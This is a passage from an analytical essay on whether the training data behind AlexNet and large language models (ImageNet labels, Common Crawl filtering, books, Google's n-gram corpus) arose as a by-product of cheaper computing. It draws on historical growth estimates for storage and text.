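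Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010 and only four in 2011. Li called the gains incremental and began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. All eleven teams in 2010 had access to the same training photographs, yet their error rates ranged from 28.2% to 78.7%, so plentiful data did little to help a poor method. The good conventional methods also stopped improving. The Xerox laboratory's error rate fell from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then rose to 27.1% in 2012.

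Error rates from different years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and exchanged 90 for breeds of dog in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 AlexNet paper with a new prologue, gives a better comparison. They also trained their network on the photographs of the 2010 contest, and its error rate on the 2010 test was 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner. Both systems used the same labelled photographs, so the improvement must have come from the method and the computing it used.

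More photographs also seem to have helped, though much less. The official table of ImageNet (2012) lists a second Toronto entry, which used additional images from the larger collection and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for the first. People usually quote the lower figure. The two entries may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to the value of the extra images. AlexNet won easily on either figure, and in ImageNet's own analysis it beat the runner-up in nearly all categories.

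### How AlexNet used the photographs

AlexNet was the same general type of network as Le Cun's 1989 digit reader, with eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were designed for video games. The whole network did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so they put half of the units on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers.

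In AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues also replaced the squashing function of earlier networks with one that passed on a positive sum unchanged and replaced a negative one with zero. In a test, a smaller network with this change reached a given training error in a sixth as many passes through the data. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

Even 1.2 million labelled photographs were too few for a network of this size. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels together carry about 12 million bits, a fifth of the number of parameters. The network could therefore memorise much of its training set. To make memorising harder, the team shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random 224-by-224 square, and sometimes mirrored it. This multiplied the number of possible training pictures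 by 2,048. They also shifted the colours at random and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that they would have had to use a much smaller network without the shifted and mirrored copies. Making the copies added no training time, because the computer's main processor prepared each batch while the graphics cards trained on the previous one. Computing therefore made up for part of the shortage of labels, but only because a shifted picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. Even so, 2,048 versions of one photograph are far less useful for training than 2,048 different photographs.

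In 1998 LeCun described a network with seven layers and 60,000 parameters that read documents. Fourteen years later, AlexNet had one more layer and a thousand times as many parameters, but according to Understanding AI its design differed in few other ways from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The number of parameters had doubled about every 17 months, in line with Bostrom's assumption in 1998 that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months.

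The number of labelled photographs did not grow along a steady curve of this kind. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the contest on which Li's team modelled their own, had 19,737 images, while the first ImageNet contest had 1,461,406, or 74 times as many. The jump came from one team's decision to build a much larger dataset. Cheaper computing may still have made that decision possible, since Mechanical Turk and large image search engines were both fairly new.

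### What cheaper computing supplied

The graphics cards mostly fit the trend that Moravec extrapolated. Gamers paid for their development, and Nvidia did not design them for neural networks. But scientists could use them easily only because Nvidia had released CUDA in 2006, a system for running other kinds of programs on the cards. Investors disliked the expense, and CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009. So even the hardware depended partly on Nvidia's willingness to keep supporting an unpopular product.

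The photographs and search engines used to build ImageNet also existed for purposes other than computer vision research. Deng and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 3 billion photographs on the website Flickr alone.

Cheap hardware contributed little to WordNet, which grew out of a theory about human memory and decades of work by linguists. But WordNet was probably replaceable, since somebody with a good dictionary could have drawn up a workable list of 1,000 kinds of object. Li and Deng observed in 2017 that relatively few researchers had used WordNet's hierarchy, and that most still trained on about a million images instead of the full ImageNet collection.

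Mechanical Turk is harder to classify. It was partly a by-product of the trends in computing, because it depended on cheap computers and internet connections in many countries. But the platform only made it easier to find workers, divide the job among them and pay them. Each worker still had to look at the pictures and judge them, and a faster processor would not have sped up this work. The labels were therefore an independent precondition of AlexNet. How much this matters for the hardware forecasts depends on how hard the labels were to get once computers could use them, and on how many other tasks needed something similar.

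### Neural networks that won without ImageNet

Neural networks had begun to outperform other methods outside image recognition before 2012. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. The group did not need a new dataset, because speech researchers had been recording and transcribing examples for decades.

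Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland trained accurate image-recognition networks without ImageNet. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that LeCun and Corinna Cortes released in 1998, they brought the error rate below 0.3%, which Krizhevsky and colleagues say approaches human performance. Cireşan's group trained its networks on graphics cards and enlarged the training set with altered copies of the digits, as the AlexNet team later did with photographs. Its networks also beat other methods at recognising traffic signs.

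These results support the hardware argument. For handwritten digits, the data of 1998 was enough, and better results came from faster computers and improved methods. The speech results also support it, although companies and universities had paid for those recordings. A history that begins with ImageNet overstates how much deep learning depended on one dataset.

But digits and traffic signs are easy cases. There are only ten digits, and each traffic sign has a fixed design, so tens of thousands of examples cover most of the variation. A dog in a photograph may be any breed, seen from any angle and partly hidden. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that recognising objects in realistic settings requires much larger training sets. They had an interest in presenting their task as difficult, but their network overfitted even with 1.2 million photographs, which supports their claim. The earlier successes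 show that neural networks would have come back into use without ImageNet, but not whether they would have learned to recognise everyday objects.

ImageNet also provided a clear, shared test, which the earlier results could not. The ImageNet team says on its website that the field needed such a test as well as more training data. Many researchers were so sure that vision systems had to be designed by hand that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The contest organisers kept the answers to the test photographs secret, which made AlexNet's result hard to dismiss. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used networks of the same kind. The test set had 100,000 photographs, far fewer than the training set, so some of ImageNet's influence did not depend on the size of its training set.

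### Would somebody else have made the labels?

Large photograph collections, programmable graphics cards and better training methods arrived within a few years of one another. The history of one success can show how people combined them, but not how much each contributed. Understanding AI states that AlexNet would not have succeeded without ImageNet. This is probably true of a network with 60 million parameters, but measuring how much the photographs mattered would require training the same network on a tenth or a hundredth of them and comparing the results.

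A single case is even weaker evidence of what would have happened if Li had taken her mentor's advice. Other groups were building image collections at the time, and some also drew on WordNet or paid people through Mechanical Turk. SUN, the largest carefully labelled collection that Li and Deng list for comparison, had 131,000 images in 2010, less than a hundredth of ImageNet's total. So others had similar ideas, but nobody else was close to carrying them out at that scale.

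A government or a large company could have afforded ImageNet's labels even in the 1990s. Li and Deng's original plan called for 600 million seconds of work, or about 167,000 hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $10 an hour. If people worked ten times more slowly than the plan assumed, the labels would cost about $17 million, no more than a supercomputer did in 1998. But there was little reason to pay for them, because millions of photographs would have been hard to find and no computer available could train a network like AlexNet in a week.

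After 2012 there was a strong reason to pay for labels, because within months of the contest Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed. Before then, somebody had to make the labels without knowing whether any program could use them. If Li had not done so, the speech results would probably have led another group to try within a few years. That is a guess, but even a five-year delay would be shorter than the shift in Moravec's forecast if his brain estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

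## How web pages and scanned books became training text

Unlike the labels that Fei-Fei Li commissioned for ImageNet, the text for language models already existed, but engineers still had to copy and clean it, and to convert printed books into digital text. How much this matters for the hardware forecasts depends on when enough machine-readable text existed and how much human work it took to make it usable.

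### The web when the forecasts appeared

Lawrence and Giles (1998), in *Searching the World Wide Web*, estimated that search engines could reach at least 320 million web pages in December 1997, just before Moravec and Bostrom published their forecasts. They based this on the overlap between different engines' results. If one engine lists a tenth of the pages that a second engine finds, it probably covers about a tenth of the web, so the total is about ten times its own page count. Engines tend to find the same popular pages, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

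A year later, Lawrence and Giles (1999) counted more directly. For *Accessibility of Information On the Web*, they tried 3.6 million random internet addresses and found a web server at one in 269. Many of these were printers, empty sites or private systems. After excluding those, they estimated that 2.8 million servers held public pages. They downloaded the pages of 2,500 such servers and found an average of 289 pages each, with 7.3 kilobytes of text per page. That makes about 800 million pages and 6 terabytes of text. The true total may have been higher, because a few giant sites hold a large share of pages and a small random sample can easily miss them.

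At 6 to 10 bytes per word, 6 terabytes is between 600 billion and a trillion words. If pages were about as long in December 1997, the 320 million pages then on the web held roughly 230 to 390 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens. So when the forecasters wrote, the web already held about as much raw text as GPT-3 was later trained on, although that text was in many languages and full of menus, advertisements and repeated pages.

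The linguists Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, estimated how much text the web held from the frequency of very common words. "The" makes up about seven in every hundred words of written English, so the number of times it appears in a search engine's index shows roughly how many English words are there. They averaged the results for several such words and found 76.6 billion words of English in AltaVista in March 2001, a lower bound for the web because AltaVista covered only a fraction of it. From the number of pages Google claimed to search in 2003, they estimated that about two trillion words were available in all languages. The standard collection of British English at the time had taken years to assemble and held 100 million words.

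Machine-readable text was scarce in the 1990s, but much more text existed on paper. Giles (1999), in *Searching the web*, noted that the web was still smaller than the Library of Congress. Large libraries had owned ten million books for decades, which at 100,000 words per book is a trillion words.

### Copies of the web

A program called a crawler copies the web by downloading a page, following its links to other pages, and repeating the process. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, began preserving web pages this way in 1996. Search companies also needed copies, because they could not search the live web for every query.

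McGarvey (2000), in *Search Us, Says Google*, interviewed Sergey Brin and Larry Page about Google's beginnings. As students at Stanford, they had waited on the university's loading dock and asked people who had received new computers whether they could spare one. They paid about $15,000 for their first terabyte of disks. At that price, storing the whole text of the 1999 web would have cost $90,000. By late 2000 Google had 6,000 computers and an index of more than a billion pages, and advertising was beginning to pay for them. Page wanted access to all the public information in the world.

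Google did not release its copy. Most of the text in published training sets comes instead from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and gives the results away. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that crawling at this scale takes considerable money and expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic now run their own crawlers, but Common Crawl spared everybody else the expense. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reports that Common Crawl supplied most of the training data for GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers.

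For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. These totals count a lot of text more than once because Common Crawl revisits many pages.

### From crawl to training set

A raw crawl makes a poor training set because most of it is in the wrong language, repeated, or not prose. Two groups that published their datasets also recorded how much they discarded at each step. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes an English collection of five trillion tokens. FineWeb, which Penedo released a year later with a different team at Hugging Face, has 15 trillion.

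| What remains after | RefinedWeb (share of Common Crawl) | FineWeb (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| text extraction and language detection | 48% | not given |
| basic quality filters | 23% | 36 trillion |
| removal of duplicates | about 10% | 20 trillion |
| further quality filters | none applied | 15 trillion |

Text extraction separates the writing on a page from the code, menus, advertisements and footers around it. Common Crawl offers plain-text versions of its pages, but both groups found too much menu text in them and extracted the text from the original code instead. To test whether this was worth the extra computing, the FineWeb team trained two language models that differed only in how their training text was extracted. The model trained on text from the original code did clearly better on standard tests.

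Next, a small language-detection program, trained on Wikipedia in 176 languages, uses short runs of characters to calculate how likely the page is to be in each language. The RefinedWeb team dropped pages whose highest score was below 0.65, which usually had no natural text, and then kept only those in English. This step removed more than half of Common Crawl, mostly text in other languages that would be useful for training a model in Spanish, for example.

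Quality filters remove spam and stray text. The RefinedWeb team used simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeated the same lines too often or had too many symbols for their number of words. Another rule cut stray lines such as "3 likes", and dropped the whole page if the cuts came to more than 5% of it. Together the rules removed about half of the remaining documents.

Such rules can easily discard good text. An earlier dataset, Google's C4, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. When the FineWeb team tried this rule, it improved the resulting model more than any other C4 rule but removed about 30% of all tokens. To find gentler rules, they measured more than 50 properties of web pages in a good sample and a bad sample of the crawl. They used these measurements to draw up 16 rules, tested them by training models, and kept three. One of the three dropped pages where no more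 than 12% of lines ended in punctuation, which removed only 10% of the tokens.

Removing duplicates is harder, because billions of documents form too many pairs to compare one by one. The FineWeb team used MinHash, a method from the 1990s. The program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document, turns each run into a number with a scrambling formula, and keeps the smallest number. For any two documents, the chance that their smallest numbers match equals *s*, the share of all their distinct runs that appear in both. The team repeated this with 112 different formulas, in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 99% when *s* is 0.85.

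The FineWeb team was surprised to find that removing more duplicates did not always help. Removing them across all 96 snapshots of the web left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on these were hardly better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. This procedure had removed 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and the removed text made a better training set than the text that was kept, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, whereas much of the text that appears only once is rubbish. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. FineWeb's final 15 trillion tokens include many pages several times, so they contain far less distinct text than the total suggests.

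Computers do almost all of this work. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that processing RefinedWeb took up to 20,000 processor cores, and the RefinedWeb team avoided any step that involved selecting pages by hand. ImageNet had needed 49,000 workers to judge its photographs, whereas for text a few engineers wrote rules, tested them on small models and ran them on the whole web.

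Programs have since taken over some of the judgement too. Li and colleagues reduced their 240 trillion tokens to a training set of 3.8 trillion, mainly with a small program that had learned to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Models of the same size scored between 35% and 44% on a multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives 25%, depending on which version of the program selected their training data. People's ratings of page quality were of limited help in choosing that data.

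The FineWeb team had Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a smaller program to imitate the grades. The pages that scored at least 3 came to 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on them answered 57% of the questions on a science test correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on the same amount of unselected FineWeb text. Li and Deng had refused to let programs label ImageNet's photographs, but by 2024 programs were good enough to grade web pages, though they had learned to do so from text that people wrote.

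### Human votes in GPT-3's training data

GPT-3's training data shows where people used their judgement before such programs existed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists five sources for the data.

| Source | Times the model saw it | Share of training | Tokens available (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
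| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

WebText2 is an enlarged version of WebText, the training set of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI built WebText by collecting pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least 3, meaning other users had voted for them. Users voted only to point one another to interesting things, but their votes gave OpenAI free quality labels. OpenAI trusted these labels enough to draw 22% of GPT-3's training text from WebText2, although it held only 4% of the available tokens.

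The votes also influenced the selection of pages from Common Crawl, the largest source. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from its monthly collections of 2016 to 2019. They trained a program to recognise pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to choose which pages to keep. After they also removed near-duplicates, 570 gigabytes remained, just over 1% of the starting amount.

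This human selection seems to have been convenient rather than necessary. The RefinedWeb team filtered web pages without votes or a program trained on approved pages, and left out Wikipedia and other well-known sources. Their models still did better than models trained on the Pile, a widely used mixture of web pages, books and papers, and matched GPT-3 models trained with the same amount of computing. The team ran the comparison themselves and trained only fairly small models, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, but the result suggests that somebody without Reddit could have filtered the web well enough.

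OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. It had 200 billion more tokens than it used, so the supply of text did not limit the size of the training run in 2020.

### Books

Books offer long stretches of connected, edited prose. *The Pile* (2021) includes them because they help a model learn to keep track of a long passage and tell a coherent story. Copying a printed book takes far more physical work than copying a web page. An operator turns the pages under a camera, or cuts off the spine and feeds the loose sheets through a scanner. Software then straightens each image, finds the lines of type, separates the letters and picks the most probable character for each, using the neighbouring letters and a dictionary in doubtful cases. Moravec described in 1998 how this software improved as computers became faster, but faster computers did not reduce the work of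 handling the pages.

Google began scanning the collections of large university libraries in 2004 and had copied more than 20 million books by 2015. Google's *Find out what's in a word, or five* (2010) announced a tool that plots how often a word or phrase appears in the scanned books over time, along with the release of the data behind it. Scholars received tables of words and short phrases, but not the books themselves. Language Log's *Humanities research with the Google Books corpus* predicted that linguists would remain dissatisfied until they had the whole collection.

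Other developers therefore used books that were already in digital form. GPT-1 was trained on BookCorpus, which held just over 11,000 books according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). OpenAI never released Books1 and Books2, which Brown and colleagues describe only as collections of books from the internet. Books3, part of the Pile, held around 200,000 books, most of them published in the previous twenty years. They came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private website where members exchanged pirated books. Meta used Books3 to train LLaMA, and the financial data company Bloomberg used it to train its own model.

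Pirate libraries were partly a by-product of cheap computing, since copying a file costs almost nothing. But someone had to scan each printed book or remove the copy protection from each electronic one. Thousands of people did this without pay over many years, and probably few of them were thinking of machine learning.

### Copyright rulings and closed websites

Courts have since had to decide whether developers may use such text. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Google's scanning was fair use, meaning a use that American copyright law allows without permission, because Google let readers search the books but showed them only short extracts.

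The most detailed public record of how an AI company obtained its books comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought in California. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use covered training a language model on books and replacing a purchased paper copy with a scan, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

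Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, decided for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors had offered too little evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. But he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. These rulings affect what developers must pay and which copies they may keep. They came years after the models that established the method, so they are little evidence of what made those models possible.

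*Bartz* does show that a company could assemble millions of books lawfully by buying and scanning them. Libraries have also begun to release books whose copyright has expired. In June 2025 Harvard's library published the text of 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned, totalling 242 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on only a quarter more. Those books were already on Harvard's shelves when Moravec wrote, and a government that wanted a large body of text in the 1990s could have paid people to scan them.

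Access to the web has become harder. Site owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away, and many crawlers obey it, though they can ignore it. Lawrence and Giles were already leaving out pages with such notices in 1999, but few owners of ordinary sites objected to search engines, which sent them visitors. AI companies' crawlers may take the text without sending any visitors. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues checked the notices of 14,000 websites that common training sets draw on. Within about a year, new notices had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Sites that held 45% of the text in C4 also restricted crawling in their terms of service. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large part of the web, began to block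 AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

Web text was free to collect partly because its owners did not know it had value as training data. Developers could take it without asking until the method succeeded. The hardware forecasters did not foresee this advantage, and cheaper computers did not guarantee it, but by 2020 it had lasted long enough for the method to succeed.

### A trillion words in 2006

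If language models lacked only text, they should have improved dramatically once somebody had enough of it, and Google had enough by 2006. In August of that year, Franz and Brants (2006) announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that the company had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words of running text from public web pages. Language models of the time usually learned from a few billion words at most.

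Google used this text for a much simpler kind of language model, based on how often short sequences of words occur. The published counts include 5,331 occurrences of "serve as the initial" and 1,323 of "serve as the input", so after "serve as the", such a model gives "initial" about four times the probability of "input". When a model had no count for a long sequence, it used the counts for a shorter one. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained models of this kind on up to two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as were used to train GPT-3 thirteen years later. Google's translation program used them to choose the most natural of several possible translations.

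These models improved translation, but they could not write an essay or answer questions about one. They use only the previous few words as context and treat "a large dog" and "a big dog" as unrelated, which is a problem because most sentences contain sequences that did not appear in the training text. GPT-3 uses up to 2,048 tokens of context and can apply what it has learned from one phrase to similar ones. It also takes far more computation to train. Counting a word takes a handful of operations, so Google could process trillions of words. Training GPT-3 on a single token takes about a trillion operations, at six per parameter.

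In 2006 Google had enough text to train GPT-3, but nobody had computers fast enough to do it. Training on all 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the supercomputer Bostrom mentioned in his 2005 postscript, would have taken 38 years to perform them, and a machine that only matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed would have taken a century.

Google's trillion words were not all good prose. The sample that Franz and Brants printed includes sequences such as "ceramics collectables collectibles", which seem to come from online shops. If cleaning had removed the same share as it did from RefinedWeb's English pages, about 200 billion words would have remained, which is still close to the amount GPT-3 used. The same rate of removal would have left about twice as much from the two trillion tokens of 2007.

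Besides computing, a suitable network design was also missing. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Blue Gene/L could in principle have trained a network of that size on nearly 100 billion tokens in about six weeks. No one tried, and no one then knew how to build a network that would have made good use of that much training. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. For text, the data was available about a decade before the method and affordable computing.

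One can reply that only Google had the data. The company said it was sharing its corpus so that research groups of any size could "play together", but the six DVDs it sent out held only counts. *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006) lists sequences of up to five words, and includes five-word sequences only if they occurred at least 40 times. A network like GPT-3 needs whole pages, which nobody could have reconstructed from these counts. A university researcher with a good idea for a neural language model in 2006 would have had to test it on far less text than Google had. The scarcity of running text may therefore have delayed the discovery of better methods by limiting how many people could look for them.

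This explains less than it seems to. Google employed many of the best researchers in the field, had more text than anyone, and owned one of the largest collections of computers in the world, yet it did not publish the transformer until 2017. Outsiders could also get text without Google's permission. Common Crawl started a year after the release of the counts, and one of its later snapshots was enough to build C4. A university group that had obtained a trillion words of running text in 2006 would have been even shorter of computing power than Google was.

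## Whether the growth of data followed from cheaper computing

In its strongest form, the by-product claim is that cheaper computing produced the data as well as the means to collect it. Google could copy a trillion words in 2006 because disks and network connections had become cheap, and the words were online because millions of people owned computers. The chips that made computers cheap also went into modems, digital cameras, phones and web servers, which people used to write, photograph and publish. Anyone who extrapolated the price of computing was therefore implicitly extrapolating the supply of data too. Legg's argument that cheap computing makes data worth collecting also supports this claim.

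If the growth of data followed from cheaper computing, data and computing should have grown at similar rates, and when one slowed, the other should usually have slowed too.

### Growth from 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, while two-way telecommunication capacity grew by 28% and storage capacity by 23%. Their follow-up on method, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), revised the rate for computing to 61% and the rate for storage to 25%.

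Hilbert and López covered 60 kinds of technology, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones, using more than 1,100 sources. For each kind, they multiplied the number of devices in use by the capacity of one device, then added up the results. The same film takes up less disk space when it is compressed well, so they converted all stored and transmitted information to the size it would have under the best compression available in 2007.

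Over 21 years, computing grew about 20,000-fold, at 61% a year, and storage grew about 120-fold, at 25% a year. Analogue video cassettes made up most of the world's storage before 2000, and their slower growth pulls down the storage average, so this gap is weaker evidence against the by-product claim than it seems. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...*, gives separate rates for digital devices.

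| Capacity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Growth per year, 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 61% | 56% |
| All storage | 25% | 28% |
| Digital storage | 58% | 55% |
| Digital telecommunication | 38% | 56% |

Digital storage grew almost as fast as computing over the whole period, and from 2000 to 2007 computing, digital storage and digital telecommunication all grew at nearly the same rate. The digital rates are the right ones to compare because a program can't learn from a video cassette until somebody digitises it. They support the claim that the growth of data was a by-product of cheaper computing.

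The evidence that the growth of data followed from cheaper computing is weaker for the kind of computing that deep learning came to use. The total capacity of specialised chips, such as those in appliances and graphics cards, grew by 86% a year, mostly because graphics chips improved so quickly. By 2007 general-purpose computers made up 3% of the world's computing capacity. The other 97% came from specialised chips, including graphics cards like the two later used to train AlexNet.

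Hilbert also attributes about half of the growth in digital storage to better hardware in each device, a third to a larger number of devices, and the remaining fifth to better compression software. Compression depends on mathematics and programming rather than cheap chips, although decompressing a film as it plays does require a fast processor.

### Disks

Disk prices show most clearly how cheaper hardware affected the growth of data. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015), the price of storing a gigabyte fell tenfold about every 4.6 years in the long run, reaching about $0.03 in 2015. The storage a dollar buys therefore doubled about every 17 months, within the 12 to 18 months that Bostrom assumed for computing power. Computerworld gives nearly the same rate, an average fall in price of 41% a year since 1956.

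A gigabyte of disk storage cost roughly $100,000 in 1985. Storing the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text that OpenAI prepared for GPT-3 would have cost more than $50 million that year and $17 in 2015. No decision by a publisher or volunteer changed the cost of storing text by nearly as much.

Kurzweil plotted this trend in a chart titled *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar (Constant 2000 Dollars), Logarithmic Plot*, so at least one hardware forecaster explicitly extrapolated storage. Engineers call the trend Kryder's law. The Register (2014) reported a talk in which David Rosenthal, who writes about long-term storage, said the trend had encouraged people to assume that if they could afford to keep data for a few years, they could afford to keep it forever.

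But hard disks depend on different advances from chips. A disk stores each bit as a magnetised patch on a spinning platter, and fitting more patches on the platter requires better magnetic materials and better heads to read and write them. These advances kept pace with processors for decades and then fell behind. Rosenthal (2026) reports in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, using figures compiled by IBM, that the density of data on disks has grown by only about 11% a year since about 2010. Seagate worked for more than 25 years on heating the platter during writing, which allows smaller patches, and began shipping such drives in quantity only in early 2025. Flash memory, which is made of chips, kept improving by about 30% a year, but the disk maker Western Digital said in 2025 that 81% of data-centre capacity was still on hard disks.

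Anyone who used the processor trend in 1998 to predict cheap storage would have been right for about twelve years, partly by luck. By the time the two trends diverged, disk prices no longer limited how much text could be stored. Ten trillion words take up about 60 terabytes, or $1,800 worth of disk at the 2015 price. Disk prices still mattered for video, which takes up much more space.

Demand for AI now also affects the price of storage. Western Digital was raising the price of all its hard drives by September 2025, and buyers of the largest drives faced waits of more than a year, according to *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (Rosenthal, 2025). A Seagate executive said demand for storage was growing by around 25% a year, when his team had expected less than 20% (Tom's Hardware, *Seagate CCO says memory price hikes are the new normal*). Both companies sell disks and have an interest in reporting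 strong demand. Still, a forecaster who treats the growth of data as a simple consequence of hardware prices leaves out the effect of AI demand on those prices.

### Capacity and content

These growth rates for storage measure how much the world's devices could hold. Hilbert and López had no reliable figures on how full people's disks were, so they counted every disk as full. For the internet, they could compare capacity with use. If every subscriber in 2007 had used their connection's advertised speed day and night, the network would have had to carry 13.6 zettabytes that year (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). It carried about half a percent of that.

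A full disk may contain nothing that a person wrote. Hilbert (2014), in *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication Capacity*, estimated that text rose from about 0.25% of stored information in 1986 to 20% in 2007. That would be about 60 exabytes (60 million terabytes) of text in 2007, which appears to show a very large increase in writing.

Hilbert's figure of 60 exabytes of text can't be a measure of how much people wrote. In *How Much Information Is There In the World?* (1997), the computer scientist Michael Lesk estimated that everyone in the world together wrote about 160 terabytes a year, and at that rate 60 exabytes would take 375,000 years. Hilbert counts databases, financial records and any other string of letters and digits as text, along with every copy of every file. He also had to guess what was on people's disks from the kinds of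 file sent over the internet. Text on paper is closer to what people write for one another, although it also includes copies, and it only about doubled over the 21 years his figures cover, from 9,000 to 19,000 terabytes.

Lesk predicted that soon after 2000 the world would make more disks and tapes than people could fill, so most storage would hold data that computers had produced. His early work measured information by the capacity of devices, and Lesk (2012) listed duplication among the obvious problems with that method.

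Photographs fit the by-product claim better, because digital cameras record images on chips, which replaced film. Lesk cites an estimate of 52 billion photographs a year in the mid-1990s, nearly all of them on film. At that rate, people took as many pictures every two and a half hours as ImageNet contains, but they kept them in albums and shoeboxes. Hilbert estimates that almost all stored images were analogue in 1986 and that 98% were digital by 2007. People already took photographs, and cheap sensors, disks and networks turned these into files that a search engine could find. Li's team then needed Mechanical Turk's workers to label them.

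### An estimate of how much people write

Lesk got his 160 terabytes by assuming that 40 million American office workers and professionals each wrote a megabyte a year, about 460 words a day. This gives 40 terabytes for the United States, which he multiplied by four because the American economy was about a quarter of the world's. He also worked from the amount of writing and printing paper that the United States manufactures each year and again got 40 terabytes, but he made an arithmetic error, and the quantities he lists come to about 420 terabytes. His estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

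Even the lower figure is about 27 trillion words a year, more than most language models have trained on. Books and newspapers made up less than 1% of it. The rest was presumably memos, letters and reports that few people outside an office saw. So in 1997 people already wrote enough text to train a language model, but they published little of it in a form a program could copy.

Multiplying the number of people online by the number of words each of them writes gives a simple estimate of how fast the amount of text could grow. Lesk put the number online in 1997 at perhaps 50 million, and by 2024 it was about 5.5 billion. If each person types 100 words a day, counting private messages, the total rises from 1.8 trillion words a year to 200 trillion, or 110-fold. Over the same 27 years, computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about 260,000-fold. For text to grow as much, each person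 in 2024 would have to type about 240,000 words a day, more than a fast typist could produce in 24 hours of continuous typing.

The figure of 100 words is a guess, but it doesn't affect the comparison unless the amount people write changed a great deal. Even if people came to write ten times as much, the total would have grown only 1,100-fold. The number of writers is also limited by the world's population, more than half of which is already online, while computing has no comparable limit.

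Lesk made a similar calculation for the web. It had been growing tenfold each year, and he asked how long this could last. He thought the number of users might rise twentyfold, to a billion, and each might put twenty times as much online, but he doubted that either could grow much further. This gave an upper limit of about 800 terabytes of text, or roughly 130 trillion words. Common Crawl's archive up to 2023 came to 240 trillion tokens, with many pages counted more than once, so Lesk's limit was about the right size. He published it a year before Moravec's essay, and he based it on the number of users and how much each might put online, without using a price curve for hardware.

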